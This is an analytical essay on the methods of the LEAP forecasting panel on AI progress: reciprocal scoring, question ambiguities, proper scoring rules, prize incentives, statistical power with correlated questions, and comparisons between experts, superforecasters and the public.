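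This is good evidence that the method makes people try, but weaker evidence about distant events. A participant who looked up the current oil price already had a decent forecast for a date less than four weeks away, and could safely assume that a superforecaster would start from the same price. Participants have no comparable number to start from when forecasting the effects of AI in 2050.

The second study used the method on questions without answers. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. They also estimated how many would die under each of eleven policies and two packages of policies if the government adopted it immediately. The difference between the two estimates is the number of lives they expected a policy to save. The teams ranked the policies in similar order, with a correlation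 of 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected a package of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 in 2020.

Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the best single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the stay-at-home order in their question was stricter than most American ones.

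The forecasts of total deaths are more instructive because they could be checked. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but the official count was just under 379,000. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. Forecasters with ordinary incentives might have been just as wrong, but they would have been penalised for it. Reciprocal scoring instead rewarded anyone who was close to the other team's median, which was equally low.

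Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail: people may expect the others to be biased, have information the others lack, do too little work, or collude. Anonymous teams make collusion difficult, and organisers can ask forecasters to show their reasoning. Large teams that share what they find address the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. However, LEAP's members complete their surveys individually, so one person's discovery may never affect the median forecast.

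Expected bias is the most serious of the four for a subject like AI. Suppose a whole field puts some risk at 20%, and one forecaster has good reasons to put it at 5%. If the prize matters nine times as much to this person as being right, the formula gives a reported forecast of (5 + 9 × 20) / 10 = 18.5%. A bigger prize encourages people to work harder, but also to hide more of their disagreement. If nobody notices the bias, everyone can report honestly and collect a prize while being wrong.

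Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias in one another. That is reasonable for questions like the ones on which they earned those records. But on extinction from AI, the experts and superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament ended far apart. Members of either group who matched their own group's median would score well against their peers, yet at least one group must be badly wrong. Some forecasters also report something other than their exact beliefs. After the COVID-19 study, seven of 19 questionnaire respondents said they had sometimes done so, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

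### The "rapid progress" error

LEAP's best-known mistake came from a question in which members had to predict one another's opinions. In Wave 1, FRI described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the moderate scenario, it is an effective collaborator that can run projects lasting several days. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people, writes novels good enough to win prizes, and does years of research in months or less. AI counts as having a capability only if it can perform about as reliably as a human professional at a reasonable cost.

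FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for progress by then. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. But in the first version of their paper, released in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues described this as a 23% *chance* that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

Critics on an online forum pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A politician expected to get 54% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Similarly, a panel member could be sure that progress will not be rapid and still expect a fifth of the panel to say it was.

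An example shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose that the panel has 57 members, and that a forecaster sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, the forecaster expects 49 members to say so. If it is not, 13 will say so anyway. LEAP scores point estimates by squared error, and the answer that does best under that rule is the average outcome: 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 members, or about 37% of the panel. If FRI scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be the median outcome, which is 13 members, or 23%. (That this equals the forecaster's probability of rapid progress is a coincidence.)

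So this forecaster should answer 37%, and FRI would have reported a 37% chance of an outcome that the forecaster thinks has a 23% chance. Readers can't work back from an answer to a member's own forecast without knowing how that member expects the panel to vote. If a member expects the panel to vote unanimously and correctly, an answer of 23% means a 23% chance. If the member expects 80% of the panel to say "rapid" when progress is rapid and 10% to say it otherwise, the same answer means a chance of about 19%. With the voting patterns in the example, it means a chance of almost zero.

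It is also unclear which question the members answered. More than two pages of scenarios followed the question, and one superforecaster on the panel later admitted misreading it. Some members probably gave their own probability of rapid progress. If so, FRI's original description was right for them and wrong for the others, and FRI can't separate the two groups by correcting the report.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the paper in late 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the project, where readers' comments record the correction. Copies of the paper with the old wording are still in circulation.

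FRI's researchers defended the question itself, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, so a plain probability could not be scored, whereas votes can be counted. They also argued that the format separates a stubborn member's own opinion from what that member expects colleagues to think. They said the mistake had little effect on the paper's five main findings, each of which rests on several pieces of evidence.

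The last point is fair, since this was one question out of 18. The argument about scoring is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to ask only about votes. One critic suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a second question about the panel's verdict, which FRI could score. That seems right, and the extra question would take members little time after two pages of reading. FRI already accepts some questions it can't score. In the same wave, it asked how AI's effect on society by 2040 will compare with that of earlier technologies, and told members it would never resolve the answers because the matter is subjective.

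FRI will also have to decide which panel to count in the 2030 vote. It told members that computer scientists made up 40% of the panel and economists 10%, and promised to recruit a panel with that composition if LEAP's changed significantly. By the first report, each group made up between 20% and 23% of the experts. The choice probably matters little, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the expert groups.

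Another complaint is that the slow scenario is already ambitious. Besides the programming, it includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes and songs as good as a major record label's. Members who expected less had no lower option. The average expert expects 28% of the panel to choose "slow", but that share covers everything from stagnation to considerable progress. FRI answered that members were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected even less progress would naturally choose "slow", and that more scenarios would make a long question longer. It added that some members thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

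These replies justify the use of three options, but not the paper's summary of the lowest one. Murphy and colleagues described it as a world in which progress levels off close to current capabilities. A reader would not guess from this that the scenario includes household robots. If some members think the slow scenario has arrived while others find it ambitious, they disagree about what AI can do today, and their forecasts for 2030 reflect that disagreement as well as their views about the future.

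### Ambiguous questions and near misses

Murphy and colleagues excluded all the answers to one Wave 3 question because members had read it in opposing ways. The question asked what percentage of weekly classroom hours American schoolchildren would spend using AI teaching tools. The background information may have contributed to the confusion. No data existed on hours, so FRI supplied figures on users, such as a survey in which 75% of students worldwide said they had used AI at some point. If every child used AI for one hour in a 28-hour school week, 100% of children would be users, but AI would account for under 4% of classroom hours.

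The question on jobs contained a copying error. It showed members the white-collar total for 2024, 4,530,000, as the blue-collar total, which should have been about 4,178,000. FRI had calculated the blue-collar growth rate correctly, at 2.67%, but anyone who worked it out from the totals on the page would have got 11%.

In other cases, FRI can apply a clear rule and still get an answer that many people would find odd. Wave 9 included a question on when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. Two days after the survey closed on 10 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic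 says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the US order blocking foreign access to Anthropic's newest models did not count, because the models had already been released. They had come out three days earlier, on the Tuesday of the same week (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Access returned on 1 July.

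FRI was right to follow its wording, since forecasters need to know that the criteria will not change after the event. But under this ruling, the 50% is the chance of only one kind of intervention, and the chance that a government forces a leading model off the market for any reason must be higher. Even an order before the release might have been hard to judge. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reports that the Commerce Department never explained the controls, so FRI would have had to decide whether the order was made on safety grounds.

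### A checklist for judging a question

1. What will people actually measure or count on the due date, and how could that differ from the thing you care about?
2. Who makes the decision if the data source changes or disappears, and did those people also make forecasts?
3. Could two members who expect the same future give different answers?
4. Does the starting value measure the same quantity as the outcome?
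5. Which events would satisfy the wording but not the purpose, or the purpose but not the wording?
6. Does the published result describe the question that members answered?

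## Scoring forecasts and rewarding accuracy

Once FRI has settled a question, it scores the forecasts with one of three rules, depending on whether members gave a probability, a set of quantiles or a single number. Lower scores are better under all three rules, and all three are proper, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

### Probabilities

For an event that either happens or doesn't, Murphy and colleagues use the Brier score:

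(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Some papers, including *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023), use a scale that doubles these figures, so readers should check the scale before comparing scores across studies.

Suppose a member believes that an event has a 60% chance. By saying 60%, the member expects a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. By saying 90%, the member expects 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33, which is worse. More generally, someone who believes q and reports p expects a score of

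q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, their expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where lower is better. Forecasters can't change the q(1 − q) term, which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, but they can reduce the (p − q)² term to zero by reporting q. Small departures from honesty add little to the expected score. For example, reporting 70% instead of 60% adds only 0.01.

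Some scoring rules that look reasonable are not proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome, so higher is better. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%. A forecaster who gives 17% has an expected score of 0.72, but one who gives 5% has an expected score of 0.80, and a forecast of 0% has the highest expected score.

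Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is proper but much harsher than the Brier score on confident mistakes. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −6.9, but their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998. A forecaster who says 0% and is wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. The Brier score is a sensible choice for a panel of busy experts, since one careless answer can't ruin a year's record. But it hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, which are what people disagree about when they discuss catastrophes.

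### Quantiles and single numbers

For quantile forecasts, LEAP uses what statisticians call the pinball loss. If x is the forecast for the quantile with stated probability a, and y is the outcome, the loss is

a × (y − x) if the outcome is above the forecast, and

(1 − a) × (x − y) if it is below.

The experts forecast three quantiles for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, and their median values were 9%, 18% and 28%. Suppose a member gave those values and the outcome is 35%.

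| Quantile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 0.25 × 26 | 6.5 |
| 50% | 18 | 0.50 × 17 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 28 | 0.75 × 7 | 5.25 |

The 25% value was furthest from the outcome, but it receives a smaller penalty than the 50% value because the member had forecast that the outcome would probably be above 9%.

With these unequal weights, members minimize their expected penalty by reporting honestly. Raising the 75% value by one point reduces the penalty by 0.75 if the outcome is higher and increases it by 0.25 if the outcome is lower. These effects balance on average when the member sees a one-in-four chance of a higher outcome, which is the definition of a 75% quantile.

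The rule also gives members a reason not to exaggerate or hide their uncertainty. A member who gave a narrow forecast of 17, 18 and 19 would lose 25 points in total if the outcome were 35, while the member in the table, whose forecast is wider, would lose 20.25. But if the outcome were 18, the member with the narrow forecast would lose 0.5 points and the other would lose 4.75.

LEAP collects and scores only three quantiles, so it misses how members' forecasts differ above the 75th percentile. Two members may both give 28% as their 75th percentile, although one thinks the share could reach 90% and the other thinks 35% is the limit. They get the same score for that answer whatever happens. This upper range may be the most interesting part of a forecast about a technology that some people expect to transform the economy within a few years.

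LEAP scores single-number forecasts by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome. As with the question about the three scenarios for 2030, the best answer is the member's average expectation. This can be far from the 50% quantile, so the two formats are not directly comparable.

### Comparing scores across questions

Raw scores depend on the questions. A forecaster who knows every event's true probability will average 0.25 on events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Quantile losses also depend on the units. A member whose median forecast of AI investment is off by $50 billion loses 25 points, while one whose median forecast of work hours is off by five percentage points loses 2.5, even though the second error may be worse.

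To compare scores across questions, researchers usually standardise them. For each question, they subtract the average score of all forecasters and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. A result of −1 means one standard deviation better than average, whatever the subject. Murphy and colleagues say that LEAP normalises scores for difficulty and, where the answers are quantities, for scale, and that FRI often trims or caps extreme values first. Without that step, one answer with three extra zeros could widen the spread so much that everyone else's scores looked the same. They left the full formula to a later update.

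Dividing scores by their spread can undo the honest incentives of a proper rule. Suppose half of the panel puts an event at 5% and half at 20%. If the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0025 and 0.04. If it does, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.64, which are seven times as far apart. Standardising therefore makes errors count for only a seventh as much when the event happens as they would if FRI used the same divisor for both outcomes. A member who believes the probability is 10% would get the best expected score by reporting about 1.6%.

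Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a similar flaw in schemes that divide each forecaster's score by everyone's total. FRI could avoid this flaw by choosing the divisor before anyone knows the outcome, or by only subtracting the average. Few members are likely to work out how to exploit it during a survey.

Atanasov and Himmelstein review some alternatives. Researchers can compare each forecast with the consensus at the time it was made, so that people who forecast early aren't penalised for knowing less. They can also use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how much each question reveals about ability and weights it accordingly. An easy arithmetic problem, for example, can separate weak pupils from average ones but not average pupils from brilliant ones. Standardising does nearly the opposite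 on a question where everyone gave almost the same answer, because it makes trivial differences count as much as large ones on other questions.

### Missing answers

A simple average of Brier scores would give forecasters a reason to skip hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average of p(1 − p) should skip every question where the probability is between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. Someone with an average of 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should therefore skip every question between 20% and 80%, and those are often the ones where decision-makers most need help.

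In its tournaments, Metaculus adds up each person's scores relative to the other forecasters and counts an unanswered question as zero. People therefore have a reason to answer any question on which they expect to beat the average, however hard it is, but they still have a reason to skip questions on which they expect to do worse.

LEAP has a stronger guarantee. According to Murphy and colleagues, answering a question will never reduce a member's chance of a prize, and people who join late can win in proportion to the share of questions they answer. Adding up advantages would break this guarantee, because a bad answer lowers the total. A lottery would satisfy it if every answer earned tickets and better answers earned more. Murphy and colleagues do not say which method FRI will use.

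LEAP members all answer within the same few weeks, so their forecasts can be compared directly. On open platforms such as Metaculus, someone who forecasts a day before the deadline knows far more than someone who forecast a year earlier, so Metaculus averages each person's score over the whole time the question was open.

### Why a median beats most members

A group's median forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median in its 2022 tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual participants' forecasts.

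The reason is easiest to see with an average, for which there is an exact formula:

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

Suppose three people put an event at 30%, 50% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.49, 0.25 and 0.01, which average 0.25. The average forecast is about 57%, which scores 0.19. The person who said 90% did better on this question, but somebody else may be closest on the next one. To beat the average forecast over many questions, a person has to be repeatedly closer than the others. The formula does not hold exactly for medians, but errors cancel in them too, and they are less sensitive to a few extreme forecasts.

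Comparing a group's median with one person's forecast is unfair. If LEAP's median forecast turns out closer to the truth than the forecast of an AI company's head, that may only show that medians tend to be more accurate than individual forecasts. A fairer test would compare the panel's median with the median forecast of several company heads, or compare the one company head with individual members of the panel.

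Differences in group size matter less. Suppose any two members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, because they read the same news and share many assumptions. The squared error of a group's average is then 67% of a typical member's for a group of three, 51% for a group of 58 and 50% for a group of 277. Having more members would therefore give LEAP's experts almost no advantage over its superforecasters.

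The most accurate forecasters are not always the most useful members of a panel. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom give the same answer while one gives a very different answer. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, so losing one of them would barely affect the group's accuracy, but the one who disagrees may know something the others don't. Researchers can measure each person's contribution by removing them in turn and checking how much the accuracy of the group's forecast changes.

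### Prizes and extreme forecasts

Proper scoring rules work as intended when forecasters care about their average score. If only the top few win money, forecasters care about finishing among them, and the best way to do that is often to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

Witkowski and colleagues give an example in which two forecasters predict one event and the better score wins a prize. The first believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the second believes 90%. If both report honestly, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which raises her estimated chance to 80%.

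Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. In 2017 Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, held one on the American college basketball tournament. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, explained afterwards that he built one model of the games and another of what his competitors would submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. As a result, the organisers did not get his honest probabilities, and he put effort into studying his rivals that could have gone into studying basketball.

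The contest that produced most of LEAP's superforecasters also rewarded rank. Those who finished high enough received the superforecaster title and a paid trip to a conference, and some of them may have ranked that high partly by taking risks that happened to succeed.

Forecasting competitions can still reward exaggeration even when they have many questions, contrary to what many organisers have assumed. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show this in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, and also show that the best forecaster may have a reason to understate their confidence. In their model, one person knows the true probability of every event, and the rest know nothing and say 50%.

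Suppose the true probabilities are all 90%. The informed forecaster beats the others by honestly saying 90% if more than 70% of the events happen, but by saying 70% if more than 60% happen. The cautious forecast therefore has a better chance of winning, despite its worse expected score. With 32 events, the honest forecaster would lose well under 1% of the time anyway, so caution helps very little in practice. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will stay close to the truth if both could win and neither knows much about what the other will report.

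Several payment schemes can reduce these problems:

- Organisers can pay everyone in proportion to their score. This preserves honest incentives, but many small payments are expensive to administer and attract less attention than one large prize.
- Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each person's total advantage over the others, and pays nothing to those with negative totals. People with totals of 10, 20 and 30 would get 7%, 29% and 64% of the money. The site considers this effectively proper for the top quarter of forecasters, given enough independent questions, but people with totals near zero can gain a little by exaggerating.
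- Witkowski and colleagues propose a lottery in which better forecasts give a better chance of winning. They prove that no contest without some randomness can always give people a strict reason to be honest.

In their lottery for a single event, each of n people has a chance of winning equal to

1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

where a score is one minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. Anna's chance, by her own beliefs, is 50.5% if she honestly says 80% and 49.4% if she says 95%. Honesty is now the better choice, but the prize depends almost entirely on luck. With many events, organisers can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. As the number of events grows, the chance that the best forecaster wins approaches 100%.

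This second version rewards honest forecasts only if news about one event would not change a forecaster's beliefs about the others. That condition fails for AI, since a member who learned that AI systems had solved nearly all the FrontierMath problems would probably also raise their forecasts of AI investment and workplace use.

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for top performers can encourage extreme forecasts. LEAP pays its fees regardless of accuracy, so its incentives depend on how FRI divides the prize money. A few members who exaggerated would barely move the published medians, but exaggeration could distort individual records more. If members gamble on fast or slow progress, the top of the ranking after three years will include those who bet on whichever one happened.

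### How many questions are enough

Suppose each event in a series has a 70% chance of happening. One forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The better forecaster gains 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07 on the other when an event happens and loses 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13 when it doesn't. The average gain is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

The standard error measures how far chance typically pushes an average from its true value, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of questions. A difference is commonly taken seriously once it reaches two standard errors. The expected gap of 0.01 equals two standard errors when there are about 340 independent questions, but the better forecaster would still fall short of the threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of passing it requires about 660 questions.

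LEAP asks five or six questions a wave. At one wave a month, asking 340 questions would take more than five years, and resolving them would take longer. Its experts typically spend about eight minutes on a question, so each would spend about 45 hours answering all 340.

Bigger differences take fewer questions to detect. If the weaker forecaster says 50% instead of 60%, about 84 questions are enough, and if they say 40%, 37 are enough. Small probabilities require far more questions, with nearly 2,000 needed to separate a correct forecast of 1% from a forecast of 0.1% by Brier score. LEAP's quantile questions should help somewhat, since a numerical outcome gives more information about a forecast's accuracy than a yes-or-no outcome does.

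*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) offers a rule of thumb. If two people's forecasts typically differ by an amount d, the difference between their average Brier scores over N questions will have a standard deviation due to luck of less than d/√N. For forecasts that typically differ by 0.1 on 100 questions, this limit is 0.01, so a gap of more than 0.02 is probably not luck. Its author once won a contest on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup by 0.002, and concedes that this margin was too small to show who was best.

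*Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* simulates a case in which a real difference between two forecasters would be statistically significant less than half the time, even with 100 questions. A reader reasonably objected that this may only mean the simulated difference was small, since average scores among the top 20 in a recent Metaculus tournament differed by about 0.05. A panel may be able to tell good forecasters from poor ones long before it can rank the good ones.

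AI tools have made it much easier to write enough questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions on current affairs in less than a week and later to resolve them with about 95% accuracy. They used the questions to compare AI forecasters, whose time is not scarce. A human expert working at LEAP's pace would need about 200 hours to answer them all, so a panel is limited mainly by its members' time.

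### When the questions move together

These calculations assume that luck on one question is independent of luck on another, but LEAP's questions are related. If AI advances faster than most people expect, members who gave high forecasts will probably score well on questions about mathematics benchmarks, investment, electricity use and adoption. They may have understood the technology better, or they may have made one lucky guess about its overall speed. Scores on the same question asked for 2027 and 2030 are also likely to be correlated.

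If r is the average correlation between the gaps in two forecasters' scores on different questions, then n questions carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. FRI's 2022 tournament has 38 resolved questions so far. With an average correlation of 0.2, an invented figure, they would be worth 38 / 8.4, or about 4.5 independent questions.

| Average correlation | 38 questions | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | Upper limit |
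|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 22 | 40 | 48 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 13 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5 |

However many questions FRI asks, they are equivalent to at most 1/r independent questions, where r is the average correlation between them. To get the equivalent of 340 independent questions, FRI would need an average correlation below 0.003. Adding experts would not solve the problem either, because they all forecast the same outcomes. If AI progress happens to be fast, every member who expected it benefits from the same luck.

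The correlation depends on which people FRI compares. It will be high between someone who expects rapid progress everywhere and someone who expects little anywhere. It could be close to zero between two members who share an overall outlook but disagree on details, such as whether drug discovery will move faster than driverless cars. LEAP may therefore show which of two moderates has better judgement on particular questions sooner than it can show whether optimists or sceptics about AI progress forecast better, unless the optimists' and sceptics' forecasts are very far apart.

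FRI can reduce the correlation between questions by choosing ones whose answers depend on different things, such as regulation, consumer habits and chip supply. It can also give closely related questions less weight, as Metaculus does in its tournaments. Neither step removes the influence of the overall pace of AI progress, which affects almost every question on the panel.

### How long forecasting skill lasts

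High scores help in choosing whom to trust only if accurate forecasters tend to stay accurate. Geopolitical tournaments provide good evidence that they do. The contest that identified the first superforecasters ran seasons of about nine months, each with more than 100 questions. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with enough resources follow the same approach, starting with thousands of people, waiting for the outcomes and picking the top 2%.

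The known signs of forecasting skill can be grouped into five kinds. Past accuracy is the most strongly related to skill, followed in rough order by agreement with other forecasters, habits such as frequent updating, scores on tests of reasoning and thinking style, and expertise, which includes knowledge tests, advanced degrees, citations and fame. On this evidence, the citations and professional standing that FRI used to choose many of LEAP's experts are poor predictors of forecasting accuracy.

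*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found that past accuracy was the best predictor of a forecaster's accuracy in the current season, whether or not the analysis excluded people with few earlier questions. A measure of the quality of people's written explanations predicted accuracy better than older text-based measures did, but not better than past accuracy. The length of an explanation was among the weakest predictors. So LEAP's prizes for well-argued explanations may improve the reasoning that FRI collects, but the winners will not necessarily be its best forecasters.

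Even skilled forecasters who finish at the top usually lead by less the next season, because they were partly lucky. If skill accounts for half of the variation in scores, someone who finished two standard deviations better than average should expect to finish one standard deviation better next time. When few questions have resolved, or the questions are strongly correlated, skill accounts for less of the variation and the drop is larger.

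In most of this research, both the old and the new questions covered short periods. Such results are evidence that skill lasts, but not that people who are good at predicting next year are also good at predicting the next decade.

Tetlock's earlier study of political experts looked further ahead, at events one, three and five years away. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) recounts that specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from past rates on changes of leader, policy and the economy. Reviewers often exaggerated these failures, and the study did not show that experts were no better than chance. But it is a reason to doubt that deep knowledge of AI is enough to produce accurate forecasts for 2030.

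A direct test over longer periods requires scores from the same people on both near and distant questions. When more questions from its 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure how closely short-run accuracy is related to accuracy over five to eight years.

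## Reading the panel's forecasts and how they change

LEAP's median expert forecasts that generative AI will assist with 18% of American work hours by 2030. Murphy and colleagues report three ranges with this number to show how much the experts agree and how confident each of them is.

| Figure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 18% | Half of the experts gave a higher 50% value and half a lower one |
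| Range between experts | 9% to 30% | The middle half of the experts' 50% values |
| Typical expert's own range | 9% to 28% | The median of the experts' 25% values and the median of their 75% values |
| Pooled range | 7.3% to 34.6% | The middle half of all the experts' forecasts combined |

The two 9% figures are easy to confuse. A quarter of the experts gave 9% or less as their central forecast. The typical expert, whose central forecast is 18%, sees a one-in-four chance that the share will be 9% or less. The two ends of the 9% to 28% range are separate medians, so the range may not match any one expert's answer.

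Murphy and colleagues calculated the pooled range by fitting a smooth curve to each expert's three quantiles and averaging the curves using the survey weights. If you chose an expert at random and drew an outcome according to that expert's probabilities, it would fall between 7.3% and 34.6% half the time. This range is the best summary of what the experts as a group think could happen, but it is not necessarily their most accurate forecast. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that averaging forecasts this way can worsen calibration (the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen), even if every individual forecast was well calibrated.

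The spread of forecasts can also change how a result should be interpreted. The median expert expects the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. But the middle half of the forecasts runs from −4% to 5%, so at least a quarter of the experts expect a fall of 4% or more. A headline that experts expect white-collar employment to grow would therefore misrepresent many of them, though it would match the median forecast.

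### Uncertainty and disagreement

A pooled forecast can be wide because each expert is unsure or because the experts expect different things. Statisticians separate the two with an exact formula:

variance of the pooled forecast = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of their means

Suppose one expert expects 10% and another expects 30%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 10 points. The average individual variance is 10², or 100. The two means each lie 10 points from their average of 20%, so the variance between them is also 100. The pooled variance is 200, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. If both experts moved to 20% but remained equally uncertain, the pooled variance would fall to 100, all of it from uncertainty.

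The pooled forecast for work hours in 2030 has a standard deviation of 22 points. Individual forecasters' uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance, and disagreement between forecasters accounts for the rest. Uncertainty alone would give a standard deviation of about 16 points and disagreement alone about 15, compared with about 4.6 and 3.4 for the end of 2025. Disagreement therefore grows faster than uncertainty for later dates, probably because small differences in assumed growth rates compound.

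Across the questions that asked for quantiles, 49% of the variance comes from individual experts' uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between them. So a typical expert's range is too narrow to cover what colleagues expect. An expert who considered the others equally good judges would have reason to widen that range or move towards the median. In the public sample, uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variance, so members of the public disagree more, relative to their own uncertainty, than experts do.

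The exact split is uncertain because each panel member gives only three quantiles. The extremes of each distribution therefore come from the fitted curve, and variance is very sensitive to extremes. Another family of curves could give a noticeably different split.

### How the groups compare

Murphy and colleagues compared the public with the experts on 68 forecasts where one direction clearly means faster AI progress. The public predicted less progress than the experts on 71% of them and more on 21%, with no statistically clear difference on the rest. The 68 forecasts come from only 14 questions, most with several dates or quantiles, so they are far from independent.

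| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips, 2030 | 20% | 8% | 12% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of newly approved US drugs, 2040 | 25% | 45% | 15% |
| Year by which AI can do eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| People who expect AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

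The first three rows are medians. The last two come from Wave 8, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026.

Experts' and the public's forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest, so knowing which group someone belongs to is a poor guide to what they will forecast. A randomly chosen expert predicts faster progress than a randomly chosen member of the public about 58% of the time, averaged over the 68 forecasts and ignoring ties. If there were no difference between the groups, the figure would be 50%.

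Careless answering is probably not the main reason for the public's lower forecasts. Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public into halves by their accuracy on 24 short-range questions in an earlier study, and found no consistent difference between the two halves' forecasts.

The public's forecasts are sometimes higher than the experts'. The public expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 2.5% of new-drug sales in 2027, compared with the experts' 1.6%, but its forecast for 2040 was lower than theirs. Experts with low near-term forecasts often pointed out that a drug can take more than ten years to win approval, which many non-experts may not know.

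Superforecasters were closer to the experts than the public was. They predicted less progress than the experts in 26% of the 68 cases and more in 4%. The remaining differences were too small to detect, partly because there are only 60 superforecasters. If an expert and a superforecaster are paired at random, the expert predicts faster progress about 55% of the time, so the gap is more than half as large as the one between experts and the public.

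By Wave 8, superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on some questions. The eight-hour figure in the table refers to a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, which measures software tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach this level two years earlier than the median expert expected. The claim that experts expect slightly faster progress than superforecasters is therefore best read as a result from 2025.

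Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons among the four expert groups and found 32 significant differences, or 7.8%, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This counts against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI and company employees are enthusiastic. It does not show that the groups agree, because a test with about 70 people in each of two groups would miss a real gap of five percentage points on the work-hours question roughly half the time.

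Profession explains little of the disagreement, so FRI plans to look for "schools of thought", or clusters of members who give similar answers across many questions. It could then search for near-term questions on which the clusters differ and see which cluster predicts the outcomes more accurately.

### Following the same people

Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, part of a series by the research group AI Impacts. The median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task barely changed between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060), then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, so many researchers probably did revise their views, but most of the respondents were different people each time.

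Murphy and colleagues note that people who replied to the 2016 survey had spent less time in the field than those who did not, and that less experienced researchers tended to give earlier dates. A change in who replies could therefore move the median by itself.

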